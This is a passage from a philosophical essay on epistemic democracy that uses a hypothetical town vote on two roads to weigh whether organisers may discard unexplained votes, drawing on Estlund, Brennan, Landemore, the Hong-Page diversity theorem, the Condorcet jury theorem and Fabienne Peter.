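That is a low bar, and it might seem to defeat equal voting too, since one can just as reasonably suspect majorities of hidden biases. In Cerovac's account of the later theory, however, equal influence is the fallback because it treats everyone as an equal, so nobody can reasonably object to it, and only unequal votes need a special justification. This seems right, but it means the theory depends on something like equal standing, even though the 2008 formula does not mention fairness.

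Jason Brennan, the best-known contemporary defender of epistocracy, answers the objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed*. He separates the complaint that unequal representation is unfair in itself from the complaint that it will help the advantaged and harm the disadvantaged. He replies to the first that a concern for fair procedures does not lead to universal equal suffrage anyway, and to the second that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem entirely. Judging by his other writing, these might be a lottery that draws voters at random and then trains them, or a statistical estimate of how the public would vote if it were well informed. Neither reply quite meets Estlund's worry that the favoured group's biases will make its decisions worse. A random draw does avoid that problem, but the organisers' rule does not, because it selects voters by their willingness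 to speak.

### Dropping the 30 or letting them revise

To justify exclusion by its results, the organisers have to claim that the 60 residents who gave reasons are, as a group, more likely to choose the right road than all 100. A qualified resident could doubt this comparison of competence on demographic grounds. The silent residents favour North by three to one, while the others favour South by seven to five, so the groups probably differ in something that bears on the road. The silent residents may be less well informed, or they may work shifts and know the night-time journey better than those who gave reasons. In Estlund's theory, the bias that Sanders and Young describe is also a reason to doubt the filter's accuracy.

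Revision doesn't require comparing people in this way, because everyone still votes. The organisers only have to defend the general claim that people tend to judge better after discussion. Someone might doubt that claim, but it doesn't imply that her judgment is worse than her neighbours'.

This is an inference from Estlund's theory, and his text mostly supports it. He warns against relying on anything that implies conclusions about "which individuals are likely to be morally wiser than others". His condition on the availability of views requires only that somebody speak for each view, and the 25 residents who argued for North did so. He also demands that every adult be allowed to take part, but this is less decisive because the organisers can say they let everyone speak.

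Other passages in Estlund offer the organisers more support. He criticises simple fairness theories for being insensitive to reasons, since they let nothing favour one citizen's claims over another's, not even a good argument. But he usually describes better reasons as gaining influence by persuading voters, which is revision rather than filtering. He also allows departures from ideal deliberation that make up for an existing distortion, such as the influence of wealth. If a landowner had flooded the town with leaflets for North, the organisers might call their filter a corrective. But they would need evidence that the leaflets had swayed the 30, and silence is not evidence of that. They could also pay for leaflets explaining the case for South.

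Estlund's reply to the philosopher Gerald Gaus may be the organisers' best support. Gaus argued that reasonable people will disagree about which procedure is epistemically best. Estlund answered that a society could choose any of the leading contenders, as long as nobody could reasonably doubt that each was acceptable, better than random and better than the procedures that weren't contenders. The organisers could argue that filtered and unfiltered votes are both contenders, but the filter would qualify only if nobody could reasonably doubt that it was acceptable, and the 30 do reasonably doubt it.

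*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, a thesis on Estlund's theory, challenges this whole line of reasoning. It argues that qualified citizens can reject procedures that raise the power of experts but not ones that reduce the power of the ignorant. The distinction has some merit, since people who could never agree on the best judge of roads might agree that a man who has confused North with South should not choose between them. But influence over a vote is relative, so reducing some people's power raises everyone else's. Dropping 40 of 100 ballots raises each remaining voter's share from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, the same share each would have if the 60 were given extra votes and the others had none. The organisers also tested only whether people spoke, which is not a test of ignorance.

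### Brennan's right to a competent electorate

Brennan uses the jury analogy to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines jurors who ignore the evidence, fail to understand it, or convict out of malice. The defendant would have a strong complaint if the state enforced their verdict. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or by an incompetent body. Voters have the same kind of power over their neighbours as jurors do over a defendant, so he proposes to restrict the vote to people who can show basic political knowledge.

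The principle avoids the expert/boss fallacy because it gives nobody the right to rule on the basis of their knowledge. It only protects people from incompetent rulers, and the 45 supporters of South could invoke it against a majority that depends on 30 unexplained votes. Cerovac reports that Estlund thinks a coin flip would have been more reliable than a vote on racial laws in Nazi Germany, where prejudice and propaganda had corrupted public judgement. So the two philosophers agree that a procedure can be too incompetent to bind anyone.

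Brennan and Estlund disagree about what to do when voters fall short. Brennan's remedy requires a competence test, and choosing its questions and pass mark would invite the kind of dispute that Estlund thinks a public justification must avoid. Brennan can reply that an imperfect test is better than exposing people to incompetent decisions, which would be persuasive if the voters were bad enough. But that argument supports testing what residents know about the two routes, and some of the 30 might pass while some of the speakers failed. A court that discovers an incompetent jury orders a new trial instead of working out which jurors reasoned badly and counting the rest. The nearest equivalent for the town would be to postpone the vote and give everybody better information.

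### Dissenters and experts

Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, accept that legitimacy has both a procedural and an epistemic side but think Estlund misdescribes each. They argue that since citizens disagree about what a good outcome is, "better decisions" can only mean decisions that reasonable people believe to be better. Legitimacy then depends entirely on the acceptability test and no longer has an epistemic side.

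A defender of Estlund can answer that people may agree that a method tends to find the truth without agreeing on the truth in each case. They can trust trials and still disagree about whether a particular defendant is guilty. This answer works in principle, but later evidence, such as a DNA test, sometimes reveals a court's mistakes, and comparable evidence is rarely available for a disputed law. The objection is therefore serious for a law on abortion, but less so for the road, where the town can count accidents and time journeys.

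Biale and Liveriero also object that Estlund fails to treat citizens as reflective agents. If there is a right answer, they argue, consensus on it would be the ideal, and dissent would be a flaw that deliberation should reduce. They themselves regard dissent as the proper exercise of political agency. They want citizens to treat one another as epistemic peers, people about equally well placed to judge, though they admit that real abilities differ. Citizens don't have to assess one another's abilities before granting this status, so the 30 would have it by default.

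The charge is partly fair. Estlund wants legal and social protection for dissent, and he never asks the losers to change their minds. But he stresses that dissent helps the public discover its errors, so someone could object that he values her disagreement mainly because it is useful. His theory and theirs still have the same implication for the filter, since neither gives the organisers grounds to assume that silent residents judge worse.

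According to Cerovac, the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija makes the opposite objection, that proceduralists like Estlund cannot give experts any special role because they give nobody a privileged position in democratic debate. He replies that she overlooks the difference between making decisions and authorising them. Estlund defines democracy as the people's actual collective authorisation of laws, and he defends elected parliaments, whose members have far more influence than other citizens over what the law says. Citizens must have an equal say in giving them that power. The town could therefore vote, with all 100 ballots counting, to let a traffic engineer choose the road.

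The town could also vote to adopt the filter. If a majority of all 100 residents decided beforehand to count only reasoned preferences on the road, the 30 could no longer say that the organisers had simply promoted some voters over others. The people most likely to lose by the rule might still object if they had opposed it and been outvoted. Much would depend on whether they kept an equal vote on repealing it. If the town filtered that vote too, it could no longer claim that residents had authorised the rule as equals.

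## Landemore's case from collective intelligence

Estlund requires only that democracy do better than a random choice. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) makes the bolder claim that democracy can be expected to do better than rule by any smaller group, even one made up of the cleverest citizens. If she is right, the 30 can argue that the organisers' filter makes the town worse at choosing roads, without having to prove that the filter is unfair or that some qualified person could reject it.

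### Sorting arguments and adding up votes

Landemore uses the term "democratic reason" for the collective intelligence of a people that decides by inclusive deliberation and majority rule. The two mechanisms have different functions. In deliberation, people propose solutions and criticise one another's proposals, so they can weed out bad input. Landemore's example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror has a vague doubt and the rest are ready to convict. He could not have settled the matter alone, but once the jurors have to explain themselves, they raise points the others had missed, and they all vote to acquit.

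Majority rule then picks one of the options the discussion produced. It counts careful and careless votes equally, so it does well only if the voters' mistakes cancel out. Landemore imagines one voter who judges presidential candidates by their competence on social issues and another who judges them on the budget. She argues that where one goes wrong, the other is more likely to be right.

Both mechanisms depend on cognitive diversity, the differences in how members of a group represent problems, look for solutions and make predictions. Landemore thinks this diversity matters more than individual ability in deliberation and as much as ability in voting. She argues that the easiest way to increase it is to include more people, even if they lower the average ability, because people with the same elite training tend to think alike. She calls this "Numbers Trump Ability". If a society is too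 large for everyone to talk, she would rather draw representatives by lot than elect them.

This gives Landemore a different answer to epistocracy from Estlund's, which is that nobody can identify the wise to everyone's satisfaction. She argues that on most political questions the whole group knows better than any part of it that one could pick out in advance. She doesn't extend this claim to every technical matter, and recalls Protagoras's remark that the Athenians let only experts speak about building a warship but invited everybody to speak about the public good. Planning a road involves both technical questions and questions about the public good.

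Landemore's argument could also give the organisers some support. Because 40 residents stayed silent, nobody had a chance to weed out any bad reasoning behind their preferences. Those preferences were added up without first being sorted through deliberation.

### Three planners and four plans

Landemore's claim about deliberation relies on the work of Lu Hong and Scott Page. Their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) reports that a team drawn at random from a diverse population of intelligent agents outperforms a team of the best performers. An agent in their model is a procedure that either improves a proposed solution or leaves it unchanged.

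*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example in which three agents, here called Ana, Ben and Cal, look for the best of four plans.

| Starting plan | Value | Ana's result | Ben's result | Cal's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

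Ana is the best of the three, but she gets stuck at B. B is a local optimum for her, a plan she can't improve although a better one exists. Ben can turn B into C, and Ana can then turn C into D. Ten copies of Ana would all have stopped at B. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this kind of gain superadditivity, meaning that tools can achieve more in combination than separately.

The example shows a problem with selecting people by ability. Ben and Cal have the same average score, so the organisers could not have used a test of individual performance to decide which of the two they could spare. But if Cal leaves, Ana and Ben still find D from every starting point, while if Ben leaves, Ana and Cal do no better than Ana alone.

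The general result is known as the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, and it assumes the following:

- All the agents rank the solutions in the same way, one solution is best, and no two are equally good.
- No agent ever makes a solution worse, and an agent who works on the same problem twice gets no further.
- Every agent sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution.
- For every solution except the best, at least one agent can move on from it.
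- One agent has the highest average.
- The agents take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can move.
- There is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each agent.

Under these conditions, there are, with probability one, group sizes at which a group of randomly drawn agents outperforms an equal number of the best agents from a second, larger draw.

### Thompson's attack on the theorem

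The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued in 2014 that the theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected.

The theorem was false because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties. Suppose that B and C are equally good and that some agents swap one for the other. Somebody can always move, as the theorem requires, but nobody gets nearer to D. Page replied in a letter that his book already required somebody to be able to find a *better* solution, though Romaniega could not find that wording in the book. Daniel Kuehn replied that a tie-breaking rule would be enough, since shoppers can choose between an apple and an orange they like equally. But a rule for choosing between B and C does not take anyone to D. The theorem can easily be repaired by assuming that, for every solution except the best, some agent can find a better one.

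The charge of triviality is harder to answer. Thompson explains the proof using a die whose faces represent six agents. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, so a random group of fifty contains all six agents and always finds the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include fifty copies of the best agent, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that agent, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares the best agent alone with a group that includes the best agent and everyone else. It does not show whether a town should consult its twenty best planners or twenty residents chosen at random, because the twenty planners are not copies of one another.

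In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn dismisses most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and complains that she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. This is partly right, since even a very artificial model can show that something is possible. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson is roughly right to conclude that "choose the best individuals" is not a conceptual truth about building teams. Romaniega's own example supports this conclusion. Romaniega says that no group without Ana could outperform her, but this seems to be a mistake, because Ben and Cal together turn A and B into C and so average 13/16 against her 3/4.

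Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment that did not rely on copies. Each of 6,840 agents had three step lengths between 1 and 20 and used them to search for the highest of 2,000 values. A group of ten agents chosen at random did better than a group of the ten best agents. Thompson repeated the experiment and got the same result, but she attributed it to randomness. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing the agents' lists of steps position by position. Thompson found that groups with the maximum score on that measure did worse than the median random group.

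The lists Thompson prints suggest another explanation. Her ten best agents have only ten different step lengths, and three of those agents use the same three steps in a different order. Her ten random agents have 19 of the 20 possible step lengths. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads anywhere higher, so the random group has fewer places to get stuck. This wider range of steps is a kind of diversity, though not the kind Hong and Page measured, and drawing agents at random is a good way to get it. The philosopher Daniel Singer's 2019 reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that diversity explains the result. Kuehn thinks randomisation is the one point in Thompson's critique with real value for democratic theory.

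The implications outside the model are much less clear. Thompson generated the 2,000 values randomly, so there is no pattern for an expert to learn. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski also replicated Hong and Page's work in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

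### From the theorem to politics

Other criticisms target Landemore's use of the theorem, not the theorem itself. She has written that a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega objects that the theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes from the start that a bunch of Einsteins can do no more than one Einstein.

The assumption that nobody ever makes a solution worse is a bigger problem. Landemore takes it to mean that people must be relatively smart, but smart people sometimes talk a group into a bad idea. Romaniega builds a rival model in which one member of a diverse group makes one solution worse, and in which the discussion ends in deadlock if one member reverses another's change. The diverse group then sometimes fails, while a less diverse group whose members never make anything worse always succeeds. His result depends on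 its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's does, and he says he does not claim that it has any social content. Still, it shows that the mathematics does not guarantee that adding a person to the group is harmless.

He also finds a contradiction between the theorem and Landemore's view of deliberation. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best solution, but Landemore accepts that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, which is partly why she needs a vote. If she says that the theorem describes an ideal, she needs another reason to think that diversity matters more than ability in groups that fall short of it.

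The model also requires the agents to want the same thing, so at best it fits what Valentini calls thin disagreement. When people disagree about the standard for judging plans, one resident can see a change as an improvement and another as a loss, so the group has no single best plan to find.

In *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), Aaron Ancell argues that Hong and Page's results count against Landemore, because they suggest that at least some undemocratic arrangements would outperform democracy. One candidate is a council drawn by lot from people who have passed a competence test. It would fit Hong and Page's conditions better than a whole electorate does, because they draw their teams from a pool of intelligent agents. Romaniega makes a similar point, though he thinks too little of the theorem to base any recommendation on it. Page, who is more cautious than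 some of his readers, told Farrell in *Diversity isn't just about justice* that people who see a trade-off between diversity and quality are right in some cases. The introduction to a simulation study, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, reports that earlier research found diversity more important for estimates and ability more important for hard technical problems.

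Even if the theorem applied to politics without difficulty, it would do little to justify counting the votes of the silent residents. Ana needs Ben because he can show her how to get from B to C. If he had kept quiet and only voted, he would have added nothing to the search. The case for counting his vote has to come from the second mechanism.

### Guesses of 40 and 70

Part of Landemore's case for voting comes from a fact about averages. If several people estimate a number and the group adopts the mean of their guesses, then

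collective error = average error − diversity.

The collective error is the squared distance between the mean guess and the truth. The average error is the mean squared distance of the guesses from the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance of the guesses from their mean.

Suppose 50 lorries a day would use the new road, and two residents guess 40 and 70. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The mean guess is 55 and each guess is 15 away from it, so diversity is 225. The collective error is the difference, 25. If the organisers throw out the worse guess, 70, because the resident can't explain it, the collective error rises to 100.

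The equation always holds, but Romaniega points out that raising diversity can also change the average error, because both terms depend on the same guesses. Landemore's 2021 claim that one more unit of diversity reduces the collective error as much as one more unit of ability therefore holds only if the other term stays the same. If the second resident guesses 90 instead of 70, diversity rises from 225 to 625, but the average error rises from 250 to 850 and the collective error from 25 to 225. An unusual guess helps if it offsets the errors of the others, but organisers who don't know the true value can't tell whether it does.

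### Two extra voters

Votes between two roads can't be averaged, so the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 is more relevant. It assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes the conditions as quite strict, but adds that large groups need very little individual competence. It is enough for each voter's probability to exceed one half by slightly more than one over the square root of the number of voters, which means just over 0.6 for 100 voters and just over 0.51 for 10,000.

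The theorem can also help show when discarding voters would improve a decision. If three independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so their majority is right with probability 0.648.

Now two more people vote without giving reasons, and each is right with probability *q*. They can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers join the minority. They spoil a right decision with probability 0.432 × (1 − *q*)² and rescue a wrong one with probability 0.288 × *q*². These are equal when *q* is about 0.55. The calculation assumes that the newcomers' votes are independent of each other, and the result changes a good deal if they are not:

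| Probability that each newcomer is right | Majority of five, newcomers always vote alike | Majority of five, newcomers independent | Majority of five, newcomers never both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.648 |
| 0.55 | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.677 |
| 0.58 | 0.634 | 0.669 | 0.694 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.706 |

If the two newcomers vote independently and guess, they lower the group's chance of a right decision from 0.648 to 0.612. If they vote independently and are each right with probability 0.58, they raise it to 0.669, even though each is a worse judge than any of the first three members. If they always vote alike, perhaps because they read the same leaflet, they must be as accurate as the others to avoid lowering the group's chance. Newcomers who are each right only half the time don't lower it if they are never both wrong.

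This supports what Landemore says about diversity among voters, and it does not need Hong and Page's theorem. She also accepts the unfavourable result in the second column. If citizens share a prejudice, majority rule will amplify it, and they might do better to let one citizen, chosen at random, decide. She thinks this is unlikely among minimally sophisticated voters in a society that encourages dissent. The organisers can't assume that their filter would help with a shared prejudice. Giving a reason doesn't make a vote independent, since many of the 35 residents who gave reasons for South may have picked up the same reason from the same speech.

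On these figures, revision also improves the group's accuracy more than exclusion does, if discussion works. Dropping two independent guessers brings accuracy back to 0.648, while informing them well enough to be right 58 per cent of the time brings it to 0.669. *More, better or different?* makes the related point that jury theorems usually ignore the time between the announcement of a vote and the vote itself, when people can become more competent.

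### Lighter votes

The organisers could give some votes less weight instead of counting each one fully or not at all. If nobody knows at the outset which road is better, an independent vote from someone who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by *p*/(1 − *p*). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the voter's log-odds. Someone who is right with probability 0.6 gets a weight of 0.405, and someone who guesses gets zero. Anyone who does worse than guessing gets a negative weight, so the town should count her vote for the other road.

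When the first three split two to one and both newcomers join the minority, the majority leads by one vote, which has a weight of 0.405. The newcomers should prevail if their combined weight exceeds that, so each needs at least 0.203. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.55, the same threshold as before. Below that threshold, dropping the newcomers works as well as weighting them correctly. In a larger group it often would not, because even a light vote can settle a close result. A correctly weighted vote from someone even slightly better than a guesser is therefore never worse than no vote, and is sometimes better.

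The vote on the road happens to have the same threshold, because it ties if a silent vote has half the weight of a reasoned one. If the residents who gave reasons are right 60 per cent of the time, North is more likely to be the right choice as long as the silent residents are right more than about 55 per cent of the time. If the silent residents are only guessing, South's lead of ten votes among those who gave reasons makes the odds about 58 to 1 in its favour. If they are right 58 per cent of the time, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of North. These odds shouldn't be taken literally, because neighbours talk to one another and their votes are not independent. But a difference in competence far too small for the organisers to judge from who spoke at a meeting can change which option is more likely to be right.

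Some recent proposals try to measure competence directly. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) suggests giving people a short assessment on the issue and weighting their votes by the result, within fixed limits. Its main general result is that weights which rise with competence increase the average margin in favour of the right option. But unequal weights can also make the margin more variable, so a larger average margin does not guarantee more right decisions. Earlier, Romaniega Sancho's *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argued that without further evidence about voters' competence, one should expect the theorem's conclusion to fail. He proposed weights that depend on how rational voters are, with a minimum of one vote for everybody. Such a scheme is close to Mill's and is open to the same objections from Estlund, but it would let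 the 30 keep their votes.

### Landemore's reply to Brennan

Landemore still held the same conclusion in 2021, when she and Jason Brennan published *Debating Democracy*. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she asks Brennan what excluding people would achieve. In her model, deliberation does most of the filtering, so one more uninformed voice "will at most delay the conclusion". She also says that an epistocracy might do better than a democracy for a while, but would eventually face a problem that it needed the excluded people to solve. In another text from the same year, she describes her argument as deductive and offers it as a benchmark for criticising existing democracies, even if it does not explain how they work. She wants them to replace elected representatives with randomly selected ones and to use simple majority votes more. She assumes that citizens, on average, meet a minimal threshold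 of competence.

Landemore's claim about delay is the weak part of her case because it assumes that nobody makes a solution worse. Her argument from uncertainty is better, and it doesn't depend on Hong and Page. A town cannot know what it will have to decide in ten years or whose experience will matter then. That is a good reason not to exclude anyone permanently, though it has less force for a single vote on a road, where the organisers already know the question.

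In Landemore's account, deliberation filters arguments. If a resident supports North because she thinks the southern fields flood, and an engineer shows that they don't, the town can discard her argument and still count her vote. To justify discarding her vote too, the organisers would have to show that residents like her do barely better than guessing, do worse, or tend to make the same mistake.

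The organisers have a little ambiguous evidence about this. If each of the 40 silent residents had tossed a coin, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would come up only about twice in a thousand votes. So the residents probably have something in common, but it could be a leaflet or experience of the night-time drive, and the organisers would have to ask them to find out which.

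## Whether a procedure can recognise better reasons without a standard of correctness

The organisers could avoid arguing about who is more likely to pick the right road by saying that their rule makes the town's decision a reasoned one, and that a reasoned decision deserves more respect even if neither road is the right one. They would then need no evidence about how well the silent residents judge. Estlund argues that there is no such middle position between fairness and accuracy.

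### Estlund's argument against the middle position

Estlund calls the position rational deliberative proceduralism and cites the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib as someone who seems to hold it. Its supporters value discussion for picking out good reasons as well as for giving everyone a fair chance to speak. But they do not claim that the results tend to be just or correct, only that a procedure that recognises reasons produced them. Similarly, a defender of fair voting claims only that a fair procedure produced the result.

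His argument against them has five steps:

1. They value discussion because it recognises better reasons and gives them more influence.
2. A procedure can recognise a reason as better only if the reason is already better, by a standard that does not depend on the procedure having favoured it.
3. If better reasons gain influence, the results will tend to reflect them, and so will tend to meet that same standard.
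4. Anyone who recommends a procedure because its results tend to meet an independent standard holds an epistemic view.
5. Supporters who drop the claim about recognising reasons have only the fair chance to speak left, which is fair deliberative proceduralism again.

Plain fair proceduralism escapes the argument, Estlund adds, because its defenders never claim that voting recognises which citizens' demands are fairer.

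The second step is hard to reject, because if "better" meant only "whatever persuaded the meeting", even a meeting dominated by a bully would count as recognising the better reasons.

The third step is more doubtful because it moves from a standard for reasons to a standard for results. A judge at a debating contest gives the prize to the side that argued better, but nobody concludes that the winning side is right. Similarly, the town might weed out bad arguments for both roads even if there is no right road. Estlund can answer that "supported by the better arguments" is itself a standard for results, since one can ask whether a decision meets it without knowing how the town decided. This answer works, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that anyone who praises a procedure for recognising reasons needs some independent standard, which both roads might meet.

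### Cohen's ideal discussion

Estlund can count Joshua Cohen as an epistemic theorist because he allows an independent standard to refer to a procedure, as long as that procedure is not the one that actually produced the decision. For Cohen, a decision is legitimate if equals *would* agree to it in an ideal discussion, and he wanted real institutions to mirror that discussion as far as possible. Estlund infers that institutions that do so will usually, though not always, reach the result the ideal discussion would have. He admits that this conflicts with Cohen's remark that deliberation determines what is good, and suggests that Cohen must have meant ideal deliberation.

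Min (2020), in *Two Concepts of the Epistemic Value of Public Deliberation*, reads Cohen differently. He quotes another version of the formula, in which outcomes are legitimate if they *could* be the object of a free and reasoned agreement. He also quotes Cohen's statement that the common good consists of the interests and aims that survive deliberation. On this reading, the residents make one of the roads good by discussing them, so there is no good road for them to discover.

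The choice between "would" and "could" matters for the town. If ideal residents would agree on South, North is a mistake. If they could agree on either, both roads are legitimate, and the standard rules out only choices like a route that a majority picked to spite one family. But even this permissive standard is independent of the actual vote, because the town could still vote for the spiteful route. To avoid Estlund's conclusion, Cohen would have to say that the town's actual discussion determines what is good, however badly it went, and he is unlikely to have meant that.

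### Thin and thick standards for a reason

Any filter needs a standard for what counts as a reason. On a thin standard, a reason is any consideration that others can understand. On a thick standard, it must also support the conclusion. To see how much depends on this, suppose the 60 residents who spoke gave the following reasons:

- 15 supporters of South said that the bridge on the northern route was too weak for lorries. An inspection report shows that it is strong enough.
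- 12 supporters of South wanted to save a wood on the northern route.
- 8 supporters of South said it would give children a safer walk to school.
- 15 supporters of North said it would shorten the drive to the hospital.
- 10 supporters of North said it would bring customers to their own shops.

The organisers could then apply stricter and stricter rules, each of which includes the ones before it:

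| Preferences the organisers exclude | What they have to judge | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 55 | 45 |
| Those without a reason others can understand | Whether the words make sense | 25 | 35 |
| Those based on a false claim | Whether the bridge is strong enough | 25 | 20 |
| Those based on private advantage | Whose benefit the road should serve | 15 | 20 |
| Those based on saving the wood | Whether only travel and safety matter | 15 | 8 |

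The winner changes at every step. With the thin standard, the organisers can exclude 40 people without any view about what makes a road good. But they have no grounds to say that the remaining preferences rest on better reasons, because 15 of the people they kept are wrong about the bridge.

With the thick standard, they can exclude 55 people before they need a view about what the town should want from a road, but they do need a view about the facts, which may also be controversial. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, points out that people may reasonably disagree about which considerations count as evidence or as reasons. For example, a resident who has seen the bridge shake may trust what she saw over what the inspector says.

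Excluding the shopkeepers is a further step. Peter says that a policy's benefit to one person may be a reason for that person to prefer it, but does not as such deserve much weight in other people's deliberation. She requires public reasons to be potentially acceptable to others. Requiring only that reasons be intelligible would not exclude the shopkeepers, because their neighbours understand their reasons. Even so, ten busier shops might be good for the town. And once the organisers exclude the people who want to save the wood, they have decided what makes a road good and could compare the two roads directly instead of sorting people's reasons.

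### Peter's pure epistemic proceduralism

Peter gave the fullest reply to Estlund in 2008, arguing that a procedure can produce knowledge without an outside standard of correctness. She borrows two terms from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In a veritistic epistemology, the value of a practice depends on how well it leads people to true beliefs, while in a proceduralist epistemology it depends on the practice's own merits as a way of inquiring. Peter thinks Estlund assumes a veritistic epistemology.

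Her alternative comes from the philosopher of science Helen Longino. Scientists share background assumptions that they rarely notice, and Longino holds that criticism from people with other perspectives brings these into view. For her, such criticism is part of what makes a claim knowledge. She sets four conditions:

- There are publicly recognised places for criticism.
- Defenders and critics of a claim respond to one another.
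- People judge claims by public standards, which they can also question.
- Intellectual authority is roughly equal, so that wealth and power do not buy credibility.

Peter holds that a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation that satisfies both conditions like these, which she calls epistemic fairness, and conditions of political equality.

Peter gives two arguments for leaving correctness out. The first starts from people's reasonable disagreement about what is valuable. Following Amartya Sen, she says that people are agents who form their own goals, as well as beings whose lives can go well or badly. To respect them as agents, a society has to let them take part in judging how it should be arranged. The second argument concerns what Sen calls the constructive function of democracy, in which people learn from one another and even work out what they need. The residents might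 meet to choose between two roads and discover that most of them would rather have a bus. A coin toss cannot produce this learning, so Peter rejects the strong form of Estlund's objection, that a coin would be just as fair. She accepts a weaker form, that defenders of fairness alone do not explain what this learning consists of.

Peter also thinks Estlund's approach explains lasting disagreement poorly. If every question has a correct answer, someone who still disagrees after a good discussion is either right or mistaken. Peter objects that continued dissent can clarify problems that people do not yet understand. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had already drawn a similar point from John Dewey, who saw democracy as a kind of social experiment. On this view, dissent after a decision can reveal its defects and prompt a search for something better. Peter agrees, but she thinks Dewey's theory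 requires people to share goals, because otherwise they cannot agree whether an experiment worked. In the town, the people who want to save the wood and those who want a shorter drive to the hospital may disagree forever without either side having made a mistake.

This is persuasive about values. But on Estlund's theory, the person who is wrong may just as well be in the majority, so Estlund can value dissent too. He and Peter disagree about whether there are disputes in which nobody is wrong.

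Peter's reply works less well for facts. She admits that her claim to do without an outside standard is less straightforward for two of her four conditions, the response to criticism and public standards. Suppose that two towns satisfy all four conditions but reach opposite conclusions about whether the same bridge can carry lorries. On a purely procedural account, the two conclusions have equal standing, although acting on one of them could make the bridge collapse. Peter could say that a town's public standards would include a load test. But people can apply a load test without asking how the town reached its conclusion, so the test is independent in Estlund's sense.

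Peter's theory gives the organisers little help with either standard. They can complain that the silent residents did not respond to criticism, but Longino's conditions apply to the discussion, and political equality still applies to the vote. Peter leaves open exactly what political equality requires, so she doesn't strictly rule out even the thin filter, but she gives no argument for it. Under the thick standard, the organisers could dismiss the claim about the bridge if the town's public standards included inspection reports and residents could challenge them. They could not dismiss the view about the wood without treating a reasonable difference in values as an error.

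### What Peter has changed

Peter later gave up part of this view. In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy* (2016), she accepts that accuracy or truth is the only epistemic end, so deliberation has a standard outside itself. But she now argues that discussion has its own value when nobody can apply that standard.

Peter contrasts two cases. In the first, a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, and the only question is whether it would be stable. The town engineer can answer that, so a vote would be redundant. In the second, experts have examined the same evidence and still disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, and parliament, the press and families are divided too. Peter argues that people who regard one another as equally likely to be wrong should then become less confident in their own views. She regards the value of this adjustment as procedural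 because people owe it to one another even if it makes someone's belief less accurate. In such cases, she still holds that a decision is legitimate if and only if an appropriate deliberative procedure produced it.

In the same paper, Peter uses the bridge case against Estlund. She says that if somebody knows which decisions are correct, epistemic considerations favour letting that person decide. If the people should decide anyway, the reason must be something other than knowledge. She thinks Estlund faces this dilemma because somebody has to know which procedure is best at reaching correct decisions. But Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule, and he needs much less knowledge than Peter suggests. As Min explains, Estlund tests procedures partly by whether they avoid evils that no reasonable person disputes, such as genocide. Someone can know that a procedure is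 good at avoiding genocide without knowing what the minimum wage should be.

One of Peter's examples comes close to the organisers' rule. Some members of a committee have thought carefully about the evidence, as the quality of their arguments shows, while others respond with a gut reaction. Peter says that the careful members may discount the others' views. She also says that a view may sometimes be ignored completely, and adapts an example from the philosopher David Christensen. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates that they owe £26 each while the other calculates £28, both should doubt their sums. If one of them calculates £280 each, which is far more than the whole bill, the other can stick to his own figure.

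But Peter is describing how people should form their own beliefs. A resident may give the opinions of the 30 little weight when she decides how to vote, but they will still have 30 votes. To discount their opinions, she also needs some sign that they have judged badly. Silence isn't enough, because people who say nothing may have thought as hard as anyone.

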